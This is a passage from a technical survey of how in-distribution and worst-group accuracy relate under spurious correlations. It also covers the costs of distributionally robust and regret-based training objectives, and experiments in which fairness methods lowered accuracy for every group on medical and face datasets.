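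For nearly every pretrained network, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushes the members of each set to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of in-distribution accuracy and made the pattern obvious. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a peak, then fell.

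Teney and colleagues then kept only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and put all ten pretrained networks on one plot. The falling pattern disappeared because the differences between networks were large enough to hide the pattern within each. The points instead formed a vertical line, with models of almost equal in-distribution accuracy varying widely in their accuracy at the new hospital. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found such vertical lines and no inverse relations, and Teney and colleagues argue that studies like it sampled too narrow a range of models.

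The Camelyon17 experiment involves one dataset and linear classifiers on fixed features. In further experiments with ordinary training methods, recording both accuracies after every epoch, Teney and colleagues found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets:

- On Waterbirds and on a set of research abstracts split by date, the conflict was clear both within and between methods.
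- On CivilComments, it was pronounced when they fine-tuned a whole language model but minimal when they trained only a last layer.
- On yearbook portraits from different periods, the relation was mostly positive, with a small conflict among the most accurate models.
- On hospital readmissions, balancing the classes improved both accuracies, and choosing by shifted accuracy instead of in-distribution accuracy gave at most a marginal advantage.

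Teney and colleagues also prove that an inverse relation can arise in linear regression. Adding a spurious feature always lowers the loss on data like the training data, because the feature carries some information there, but it raises the loss on shifted data if the feature's behaviour changes enough. In practice, they expect a positive relation under mild shifts and an inverse one only when features that help in training become misleading.

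Whether the two accuracies rise together can depend on how a network fits its training labels as well as on the dataset. The experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used images of digits whose colour is spuriously correlated with their label. When some training labels were wrong and the networks fitted every label, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy on a test set with a weaker colour correlation. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean, or when they were noisy but training was stopped early.

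### Architecture and pretraining

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, the broadest comparison of architectures on the standard group benchmarks, trained 78 ERM models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on FMoW-WILDS and 40 on chest X-rays. Its average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data. Average and worst-group accuracy rose together linearly on FMoW-WILDS and roughly linearly on the X-rays. On Waterbirds, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% regardless of their average. On CelebA, the two accuracies did not consistently rise together among the best models. A ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy, 51%, with an average of 95.45%, while the much larger ConvNeXt XLarge averaged 96.2% but did worse on the worst group.

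The relation became much clearer after last-layer retraining on group-balanced data. On Waterbirds, CelebA and FMoW-WILDS, the original network's average accuracy was a good linear predictor of worst-group accuracy after retraining, and the networks with the best averages also did best on the worst group. A ConvNeXt Large reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The X-rays were the exception, because retraining the last layer seldom improved those models.

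This comparison uses each network's average accuracy before retraining and its worst-group accuracy after retraining. It shows that networks with high average accuracy tend to have good core features. The retrained classifier may not keep that high average, however, and it did not in the CelebA experiments of Luo and colleagues.

Robust training changed the features far less than the choice of network did. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ERM. After last-layer retraining, it was 90.0% and 91.1%, respectively. On every dataset tested, robust training improved worst-group accuracy by at most one or two points after both networks' last layers were retrained. Similarly, on CelebA, the ERM network trained without regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best setting,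 but the highest afterwards.

Pretraining mattered a great deal. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch did poorly on Waterbirds and FMoW-WILDS, and somewhat worse than pretrained ones on CelebA. Pretraining on labelled images worked best, but methods that need no labels came close. In the paper's results, vision transformers and convolutional networks showed no clear difference beyond what their in-distribution accuracy would predict.

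A network can learn almost everything it needs for Waterbirds during pretraining. A pretrained ResNet-50 with only a new last layer reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole network first raised this to 92.9%. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which includes many of the same bird species, reached 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. A strong Waterbirds score may therefore depend more on the pretraining data than on the training method. Fine-tuning made a larger difference to the best result on CelebA, which was 88.3% without it and 92.2% with it.

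### Rising across networks, falling within each

The formula from Park and colleagues shows how both patterns can hold at once. In it, a higher $R_{\text{core}}$ raises accuracy in every group, while a higher $R_{\text{spu}}$ raises it in the common groups and lowers it in the rare ones. Suppose better pretraining raises $R_{\text{core}}$, while the training method sets $R_{\text{spu}}$. With 95% of the data in common groups, three hypothetical networks would give these results (average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent):

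| Network | Uses the attribute ($R_{\text{spu}} = 2$) | Ignores it ($R_{\text{spu}} = 0$) | Loss in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak core features ($R_{\text{core}} = 2$) | 95.3 / 50.0 | 84.1 / 84.1 | 11.2 |
| Medium ($R_{\text{core}} = 3$) | 97.9 / 69.1 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 4.6 |
| Strong ($R_{\text{core}} = 4$) | 99.1 / 84.1 | 97.7 / 97.7 | 1.4 |

Both accuracies rise down each column of the table, where only the architecture changes, but one rises and the other falls along each row, where only the training changes. A study that trains many architectures in the same way would therefore show only the first pattern, and a study that varies the training of one network would show only the second. Comparing models that differ in both architecture and training can produce almost any pattern. For example, the weak network that uses the attribute has an average accuracy 2.0 points higher than the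 medium network that ignores it, but a worst-group accuracy 43 points lower.

In the formula, the loss in average accuracy also shrinks as the core features improve. Experiments would have to show whether this holds for any particular dataset.

Better pretraining does not necessarily help the worst group, because it may also sharpen the spurious feature. If $R_{\text{core}}$ rises from 2 to 3 while $R_{\text{spu}}$ rises from 2 to 4, average accuracy rises from 95.3% to 96.5% and worst-group accuracy drops from 50.0% to 30.9%. In that case, the two accuracies also move in opposite directions across networks.

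### Vision-language models and hidden subsets

In recent foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data for many tasks, general accuracy can rise while worst-group accuracy falls. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* covers 194 public vision-language models from 16 families. In comparisons where only model size varied, larger models gained an average of 2.6% in accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than model size did. Because the two accuracies come from different datasets, the result doesn't show how average accuracy on UrbanCars changed. It does suggest that a larger model with a higher general benchmark score isn't necessarily more robust.

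Teney and colleagues doubted that more data alone would remove inverse relations, since a larger sample from a biased source has the same bias. The fine-tuning experiments in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* produced the conflict within a single vision-language model.

A positive relation over a whole test set can also conceal an inverse one over much of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method to search for such subsets:

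1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and record which shifted test examples each one gets right.
2. Fix a subset size, and search for the examples on which shifted accuracy correlates most negatively with in-distribution accuracy.
3. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

For detecting any abnormality in chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 shifted images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (77%). Overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on such a subset falls only if accuracy on the remaining 23% rises by more than 3.3 points for each point lost on the subset. The subset included some recognisable clinical groups. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest).

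A subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower could contain about half of the shifted examples in CivilComments, about a quarter in Terra Incognita (a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps), and only 6% in PACS.

The search was designed to find negative correlations, so finding one is less surprising than it would be for a group named beforehand. Chance or label noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation persisted for models outside the search, and the examples that models most often misclassified showed only a weak relation. Random subsets had the same strong positive relation as the full set. However, a subset of 55,000 images is not a single group, and the result doesn't show how the worst-off patients within it fared.

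Some of the evidence for the positive trend may reflect how researchers built their benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that in many popular test sets, spurious correlations do not shift in ways that would hurt a model relying on them. On such test sets, ERM does well and more accurate models look more robust, because relying on a spurious correlation does not lower their accuracy.

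### Choosing models by average accuracy

Average accuracy is most useful for choosing a network whose last layer will be retrained. On CelebA, the ResNet-101 had the best worst-group accuracy of the ERM models before retraining, but the networks with the highest average accuracy had better features and overtook it after retraining. Average accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing the stopping time, the regularisation or the strength of a robust method whenever a spurious attribute matters. In the Waterbirds runs of Teney and colleagues, the epoch with the highest in-distribution accuracy was clearly different from the one with the highest accuracy under distribution shift.

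One can therefore shortlist networks by average accuracy, then compare several settings of each by both accuracies on validation data with group labels. The shortlist should be long, because the vision-language results show that a better general model can have lower worst-group accuracy. Liang and colleagues recommend plotting majority against minority accuracy for all candidates, which would show whether they lie on a rising or falling part of the curve. Plotting each network's training run separately avoids the pooling that hid the conflict on Camelyon17.

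Keeping only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy removes the evidence needed to detect a conflict with accuracy under distribution shift. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark study that tuned all its models this way and reported no correlation between the two accuracies. Its models all scored 98–99% in-distribution, so a correlation would have been very hard to detect. They make the same objection to comparisons that reject any model that gave up some in-distribution accuracy and then conclude that modern architectures outperform robust training methods.

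Engineers without labels for the shifted data sometimes estimate accuracy from how often pairs of models agree. Liang and colleagues found that this method works almost perfectly when the minority is merely rare but overestimates accuracy when there is a spurious correlation. Models that rely on the same attribute make the same mistakes, and their agreement on wrong answers raises the estimate.

The best trade-off found in one set of models can also be improved on. On Camelyon17, methods that built in extra knowledge of the task exceeded both the highest in-distribution accuracy and the highest accuracy under distribution shift that Teney and colleagues had found.

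## Why worst-case training can make a model too cautious

Robust training often lowers average accuracy because it discourages a network from using a spurious attribute that usually predicts the label correctly. Even when no such attribute is involved, a worst-case objective can do harm by preparing the model for distributions that will never occur, or by giving most of the weight to a group whose loss no model could lower.

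### Protecting against every nearby distribution

Group DRO requires someone to name the groups. A more general form protects against every reweighting of the training data within a chosen distance:

$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{Q:\,D(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

Here $D$ is a divergence, which measures how far $Q$ is from the training distribution $\hat P$, and $\rho$ is the radius of the resulting ball. Let $w$ be the factor by which $Q$ multiplies an example's probability. Carmon and Hausler, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, describe two common versions as special cases of one family:

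- The $\chi^2$ ball requires $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2]$ to be at most $\rho$.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) requires $w$ to be at most $1/\alpha$. The worst distribution then puts all its weight on the examples with the highest losses, so the objective is the mean loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$.

CVaR also has a form that is easier to optimise:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

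The best $\eta$ is the loss that a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples exceed. In *Just Train Twice*, this objective greatly reduced average accuracy on CelebA.

For the $\chi^2$ ball, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\text{mean}(\ell) + \sqrt{2\rho}\;\text{sd}(\ell)$$

where sd is the standard deviation of the loss across examples. The formula is exact if the weights $w = 1+\sqrt{2\rho}\,(\ell-\text{mean})/\text{sd}$ are all non-negative. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) establishes the approximation for bounded losses. A plain variance penalty can reward a model for making a low loss higher, but the robust objective penalises only downside risk, as *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) points out.

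A small radius gives modest protection against sampling error. With the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, a one-sided 95% margin for the mean loss is only 0.024 standard deviations. Protecting a rare group requires a much larger radius. For the ball to contain a group with share $p$ as its own distribution, the radius must satisfy $\rho \ge \tfrac12(1/p-1)$. For the 56 waterbirds on land, this makes the multiple of the standard deviation at least 9.2. The same ball contains every other set of 56 training images, including the 56 that the model fits worst, even if they have nothing in common.

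When data is noisy, an engineer may enlarge the ball further so that it still includes the clean distribution. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023) warns that this "can create unnecessary conservatism". *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) defines a "price of ambiguity", the relative loss in the optimal value of the objective, which grows with the radius. However, a worse guaranteed value doesn't always mean a different model. *Rejoinder* (2020) cites a case in which the robust classifier is the same as the ERM classifier.

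### Where the weight goes

Suppose a training set has 940 ordinary examples with a loss of 0.1 each, 50 examples from a rare group with a loss of 1 each, and 10 mislabelled examples with a loss of 5 each. The table shows how much of the training weight each type of example gets under ERM, under CVaR with $\alpha$ set to the rare group's share of the data, and under the smallest $\chi^2$ ball that contains the rare group.

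| Examples | ERM | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\chi^2$ ball, $\rho = 9.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 940 ordinary | 94% | 0% | 20% |
| 50 rare | 5% | 80% | 39% |
| 10 mislabelled | 1% | 20% | 41% |
| Value of the objective | 0.19 | 1.80 | 2.47 |

Both robust objectives give the rare group more weight, as intended, but they also multiply the weight of the mislabelled examples by 20 and 41. The values of both objectives are well above the rare group's actual loss of 1, so they overstate the danger to the group the engineer wanted to protect.

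*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger radius, $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$, to guarantee protection for a group with share $\alpha$. In this example, the radius would be 180.5 instead of 9.5. A radius of 49.5 is enough to put all the weight on the ten mislabelled examples, so the worst distribution in the larger ball would put no weight on the rare group.

The same problem arises with correctly labelled examples whose outcome can't be predicted from the inputs. Unless the network memorises them, their losses stay high however long training lasts, and a worst-case objective treats them the same way as a neglected group. Group DRO is less vulnerable because it averages losses within each group, but Phan and colleagues observed that a few outliers in a small group can raise that average considerably.

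### Filtering out the worst examples

Zhai and colleagues tested how outliers affect training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained a network by ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the original data, CVaR and $\chi^2$-DRO were less accurate than ERM, both on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. On the reduced data, both became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the labels at random, ERM did slightly worse and the two robust methods did much worse.

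The removed examples were not necessarily errors, as *Contextures* (2025) also notes. ERM is only 69% accurate on COMPAS, so many of the 1,000 were probably correct records of people whose behaviour was hard to predict.

DORO, the method that Zhai and colleagues propose, builds the filter into training:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute their losses.
2. Discard the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses.
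3. Compute the CVaR or $\chi^2$ objective on the rest.
4. Update the model to lower it.

If DORO processed the whole set as one batch with $\varepsilon$ at 1%, it would discard the ten mislabelled examples in the table above, and CVaR would then concentrate on the rare group. With $\varepsilon$ at 6%, DORO would discard the whole rare group too.

The next table gives Zhai and colleagues' results for the $\chi^2$ versions as average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. They chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, but trained them without group labels.

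| Dataset | ERM | $\chi^2$-DRO | $\chi^2$-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 67.9 / 67.3 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 82.2 / 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 90.1 / 65.6 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

DORO's outlier filtering recovers all the lost accuracy on COMPAS. On CelebA it recovers none of the 11 points of average accuracy that $\chi^2$-DRO lost, although the DORO paper claims that the method consistently improves both average and worst-group accuracy. Either outliers aren't the main reason for that loss, or the filter doesn't find them. A large uncertainty ball also contains many distributions that put extra weight on correctly labelled but difficult images, and DORO still protects against those.

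DORO's filter makes training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs was 8.9 points for $\chi^2$-DRO, 1.6 for DORO, and 0.7 for ERM.

Choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult because the true share of outliers is unknown. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at $\varepsilon$ = 0.5% and fell at higher values, while average accuracy declined slightly as $\varepsilon$ rose. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. The smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the dataset, so a stronger filter could easily remove many of the examples the method is supposed to protect.

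Their theory has a similar limitation. Their theorem bounds the worst-group loss on clean data in terms of the DORO objective, assuming the mean squared loss is bounded. But that assumption alone already bounds the loss of any group of known size, and the theorem gives a tighter bound only if outliers number fewer than about a ninth of the smallest group. CelebA is far from meeting that condition, with outliers and the smallest group at 0.5% and 0.8% respectively.

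Several later methods also try to discount outliers. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) does so for balls of distributions, where distance is measured by how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) starts with a smoother objective that never optimises for the single worst case. This objective still tends to overemphasise outliers, so the paper adds a filter.

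### When one group is noisier than another

Accurate labels and well-chosen groups don't remove the problem if the groups differ in how predictable they are. Take a model that makes the same prediction $\theta$ for everyone, with losses

$$L_A = \theta^2 + 4, \qquad L_B = (\theta-1)^2$$

These are the squared errors if outcomes in group A have mean 0 and variance 4, and every outcome in group B is 1. No prediction can bring A's loss below 4.

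| Objective | $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-group loss | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Lowest average loss, equal groups | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| Lowest worst excess risk | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.25 |

Minimising the worst-group loss lowers A's loss by a quarter of a point but quadruples B's. Group A has the higher loss at every $\theta$ above −1.5, so the group DRO algorithm would keep increasing A's weight until B had little effect on training. A's high loss comes from noise, but the algorithm weights it as if further training could reduce it.

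The group DRO solution also does not depend on group sizes. If B made up 99% of the population, ERM would give $\theta = 0.99$, with an average loss of 0.05. Group DRO would still give $\theta = 0$, which would lower the loss of the remaining 1% from 4.98 to 4 but raise the average to 1.03.

A model's excess risk on a group is its loss minus the unavoidable part, which is the lowest loss that any model in the class could reach on that group. This gives $\theta^2$ for A and $(\theta-1)^2$ for B. The larger of the two is smallest at $\theta = 0.5$, whatever the groups' shares. When B makes up 99% of the data, this choice has an average loss of 0.29, which is well above ERM's but well below group DRO's.

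Medical data often allow better predictions for some groups of patients than for others. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of tests their doctors ordered and trains the model on the plain worst-group loss. Predictions may be less accurate for patients with less informative tests, whatever model is used. Training would then favour these patients at the expense of the others, even if the model were already doing as well for them as their data allowed.

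### Minimising the largest regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, make excess risk, which they call regret, the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\Big[L_Q(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_Q(\theta')\Big]$$

This is Słowik and Bottou's adjusted DRO with each group's allowance set to its lowest achievable loss, an approach they describe as simple but resource-intensive.

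Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with two distributions, one that always produces 0.1 and one that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model may predict either 0.3 or 0.6. Predicting 0.3 gives an average squared error of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. DRO chooses 0.6 because its larger error, 0.26, is below the 0.29 for predicting 0.3. That choice lowers the error on the noisy distribution by 0.03 but raises it on the predictable one by 0.21.

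They also give an example where DRO arguably chooses better than minimax regret. The first model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions. The second has a loss slightly above 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.4 on the second. A third has losses of 0 and 1. Because the third model reaches zero loss on the first distribution, the other two both have a large regret there. Minimax regret therefore picks the first model for its slightly lower loss on that distribution, while DRO picks the second. A model that does well on one group and very badly on another can thus distort the comparison between the other models.

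They prove that, with high probability, the trained model's regret on every distribution in a finite set is at most the smallest worst-case regret any model in the class could achieve, plus an error term that shrinks as the data grow. The proof assumes bounded weights and bounded losses that change smoothly with the prediction. When the distributions are groups, the main part of the error term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the size of the smallest group, so the guarantee is weak if any group has few examples, even in a large dataset. If one model is close to optimal for every group, a variant that rescales each group's regret gives larger groups tighter guarantees.

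If one model is nearly optimal for every group, minimax regret guarantees each group a loss close to that group's own noise level. DRO guarantees only that no group's loss will be much above the noise level of the noisiest group. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the error in the regret guarantee also shrinks faster, as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. Agarwal and Zhang prove that worst-case loss under DRO can't match that rate in general, because noise makes losses vary more between samples than regrets do.

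The algorithm first fits a separate model to each distribution and records its loss. It then alternates between fitting a model to the current weighted mixture and raising the weights of the distributions with large regret. The update resembles group DRO's, with regret in place of loss. Matching the optimisation error to the statistical error takes about $n^2$ rounds, and each round fits a complete model. On Waterbirds that would mean about 23 million fits, so a practical version for neural networks would have to replace each fit with a few gradient steps.

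Each group's lowest loss is hard to estimate. For the constant prediction above, errors cancel if the engineer computes the loss and the benchmark from the same examples, because A's sample variance appears in both. But if a large network can memorise each group's training data, every benchmark computed from that data is zero, and minimax regret becomes ordinary DRO.

An engineer could instead estimate the benchmark on held-out data, but errors would no longer cancel. In the constant-prediction example, setting A's benchmark at 3 instead of 4 moves the solution $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0, which is also the DRO solution. Setting it at 5 moves $\theta$ to 1, the best prediction for B alone. With 56 normally distributed outcomes, an estimate of A's variance would typically be off by about 0.76, enough to move $\theta$ by 0.38.

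Later, *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) introduced faster algorithms for the approach. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a regret objective to language models trained on human preferences. For one choice of ambiguity set, the method only adjusts the reward of each sampled response, which adds negligible computation compared with generating the text.

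### Less confident predictions

A cautious classifier may keep the same labels and merely become less sure of them. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong at random, and the inputs give no hint which. A model trained by ERM with the usual logarithmic loss should give the common label a probability of 0.99. Under CVaR, the wrong labels make up a larger share of the examples that count, and the best probability becomes

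$$p = 1 - \frac{0.01}{\alpha}$$

as long as this is at least 0.5. It is 0.9 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.8 at $\alpha = 0.05$. At $\alpha = 0.02$ or below, the model does best by answering 0.5 and expressing no opinion. Accuracy doesn't change until then, but a system that abstains below 85% confidence would already refuse every case at $\alpha = 0.05$.

Group DRO can have the same effect when groups differ in noise. Suppose the positive label is correct for 70% of group A and 99% of group B, the groups are equal in size, and the inputs don't distinguish them. ERM predicts a probability of 0.845, the overall rate. Group DRO predicts 0.70, the best answer for A, and a model that minimises the largest excess risk predicts about 0.87. All three models assign everyone the same label, so neither average nor worst-group accuracy would differ between them.

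*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates, in models that predict deaths among hospital patients. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have a logarithmic loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one, so a worst-group objective would tend to give more weight to the older patients.

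The results largely fit that expectation. With groups defined by age, DRO increased calibration error, particularly for younger patients. Error fell only for patients aged 75 to 90, by 0.0037 from 0.0068. The harm was smallest when the researchers subtracted from each group's loss a rough proxy for its lowest achievable loss, based on the group's death rate. They measured the size of the error but not its direction, so the results don't show whether predictions for younger patients moved towards the older patients' death rate. Age was also among the model's inputs, so a sufficiently flexible model could have fitted both groups.

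A model's confidence can become more useful under group DRO even if it falls. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers abstain when their confidence was low. With ERM on CelebA, abstaining more often lowered accuracy on the worst group, because the network was especially confident about many of its mistakes in that group. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all examples raised worst-group accuracy from 65% to 75%, while accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

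Group DRO made the distribution of confidence over right and wrong answers much more similar between the worst group and the whole population. Abstaining then improved worst-group accuracy consistently on all five datasets that Jones and colleagues tested. These results concern whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which a model can do well even if all its probabilities are too low.

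Other forms of DRO may help calibration. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses Wasserstein DRO to improve the calibration of image classifiers trained on blends of pairs of images. Reducing an overconfident model's confidence can bring its probabilities closer to the truth, but doing the same to a well-calibrated model makes its calibration worse.

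## Experiments in which robust or fair training lowered accuracy for every group

Group DRO and last-layer retraining usually raise accuracy for the worst group and lower it somewhat for the others. In several experiments on medical data and photographs of faces, training meant to make a classifier fairer lowered accuracy for every group, including the one it was supposed to help.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for narrowing the gap between groups by making better-off groups worse off without helping the others. Methods that equalise performance across groups are especially prone to this. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another. If it decided half of all cases by coin toss, its accuracy would fall to 70% and 65%. A penalty on the gap would favour this change because the gap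 halves, but an objective that maximises worst-group accuracy would not, because the worst group loses 15 points. Worst-group methods can still lower accuracy for every group, but their objective does not reward harming the better-off group.

Equal opportunity and equalised odds, two common measures of equality, share the weakness that a classifier can satisfy them perfectly by giving everyone the same answer. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds) in every group, and equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate.

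### Chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, tested both robust and fair training methods on MIMIC-CXR (376,206 images from Boston) and CheXpert (222,792 images from Stanford). They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a pretrained image network, to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any finding, and grouped patients by sex, age or ethnicity. Their main baseline was balanced ERM, which samples every group equally often.

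Three of the equalising methods add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ to the loss. The first trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the classifier's score, and penalises the classifier when the predictions are correct. The second penalises differences between the groups' score distributions, and the third penalises differences between their mean scores. With $\lambda = 0$, all three are identical to balanced ERM.

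As the penalty strength $\lambda$ increased, the gaps between ethnic groups in true and false positive rates closed. But AUROC fell sharply at high values of $\lambda$, calibration error rose, and no group did better at any value, since any increase in the true positive rate came with a higher false positive rate. When Zhang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by worst-group AUROC, they selected weak penalties and the gaps remained.

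Some loss of calibration was unavoidable. Let $a$ be a model's mean score for patients with the label, $b$ its mean score for patients without it, and $p$ the share of patients with it. If the model is calibrated, its overall mean score equals $p$:

$$ap + b(1-p) = p$$

For given $a$ and $b$, only one value of $p$ satisfies this equation, unless the model is perfect ($a = 1$, $b = 0$). In MIMIC-CXR, the "no finding" label applies to 34.6% of White patients and 44.3% of Black patients. An imperfect model therefore can't have the same $a$ and $b$ for both groups and be calibrated for both.

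If two groups have identical score distributions for each label, they must have the same AUROC. That only requires the better-off group's AUROC to fall to the worse-off group's level, so it doesn't explain why AUROC fell in every group. The worse-off group's AUROC must have fallen for another reason.

The worst-group methods (group DRO, two-stage upweighting and a method that learns which examples to upweight) didn't level down in this way, but none was significantly better than balanced ERM on any measure. The last two seemed to rank patients less well and had worse calibration.

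### Patient records

Pfohl and colleagues also found no gains when they used hospital records. They compared ordinary ERM trained on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, model selection by worst-group performance, and five versions of DRO. Their five prediction tasks used sets of up to 212,140 patients from three databases.

With few exceptions, no alternative beat ordinary ERM for any group. In predicting deaths in hospital, balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients, from 0.0065 to 0.0030. Selecting models by worst-group AUROC raised AUROC for women by 0.007 but did not raise it for the worst-off group. Most of these results show methods failing to help, as group DRO also did on FMoW-WILDS, rather than levelling down. The clearest harm came from DRO with age groups, which worsened both AUROC and calibration, mainly for younger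 patients.

### Face attributes

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of methods on CelebA, including oversampling, fairness penalties, adversarial removal of information about sex, and synthetic images. Averaged over 13 labels, accuracy fell for both sexes under every existing method, compared with that method's own unmodified baseline. The sex with higher accuracy lost more, so the gap narrowed.

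The paper's own method, g-SMOTE, was the only one to raise accuracy for the worse-off sex. It uses an image generator to blend a training image with similar images that share its label. An adaptive version adds blended images to whichever group does worst on held-out data. In a further test with 32 labels and 10,000 training images, the adaptive version raised average accuracy from 89.41% to 89.57% and the lower of the two sexes' accuracies from 85.68% to 85.93%. But the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so the more accurate model was worse by the standard of equal opportunity. In the main comparison, g-SMOTE lowered true positive rates, so whether it helped depends on the measure.

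The usual trade-off reappeared when Zietlow and colleagues defined four groups by sex and label. With 160,000 training images, adaptive g-SMOTE raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. Better generalisation helped both sexes but didn't remove the trade-off between groups with different labels.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

These early studies did not establish whether better tuning would prevent the losses. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, used over 10,000 GPU hours to tune ERM and 13 other methods on seven image datasets with two groups each, including two datasets of skin conditions. They averaged every result over five runs and, when selecting models, favored those that improved both groups on validation data.

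The table counts the outcomes on test data, relative to ERM. The last row covers all 13 methods, one of which could not run on one dataset.

| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-off group better | Only the better-off group better | Both groups worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (random distortions of training images) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
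| GapReg (penalises differences between groups) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| MCDP (penalises differences between groups) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All 13 methods | 29 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

The trade-off people usually expect, in which the worse-off group gains and the better-off group loses, occurred in only nine of 90 comparisons. Both groups lost in more than four times as many comparisons.

MCDP caused severe levelling down on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images with patients grouped by age. It raised the equalised-odds score from 86.8 to 99.5 out of 100, but AUROC in the worse-off group fell from 84.7% to 80.3%. The better-off group's AUROC fell to 83.4%, lower than the worse-off group's original 84.7%.

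Group DRO also left both groups worse off on five datasets, but its losses were much smaller. Its overall accuracy or AUROC never fell by more than 1.3 points, while MCDP lost 5.4 points on HAM10000 and 6.3 on CelebA. But penalising differences helped on Fitz17k, a set of skin images grouped by skin tone, where MCDP raised overall AUROC from 89.7% to 91.7% and AUROC in the worse-off group from 88.4% to 90.5%.

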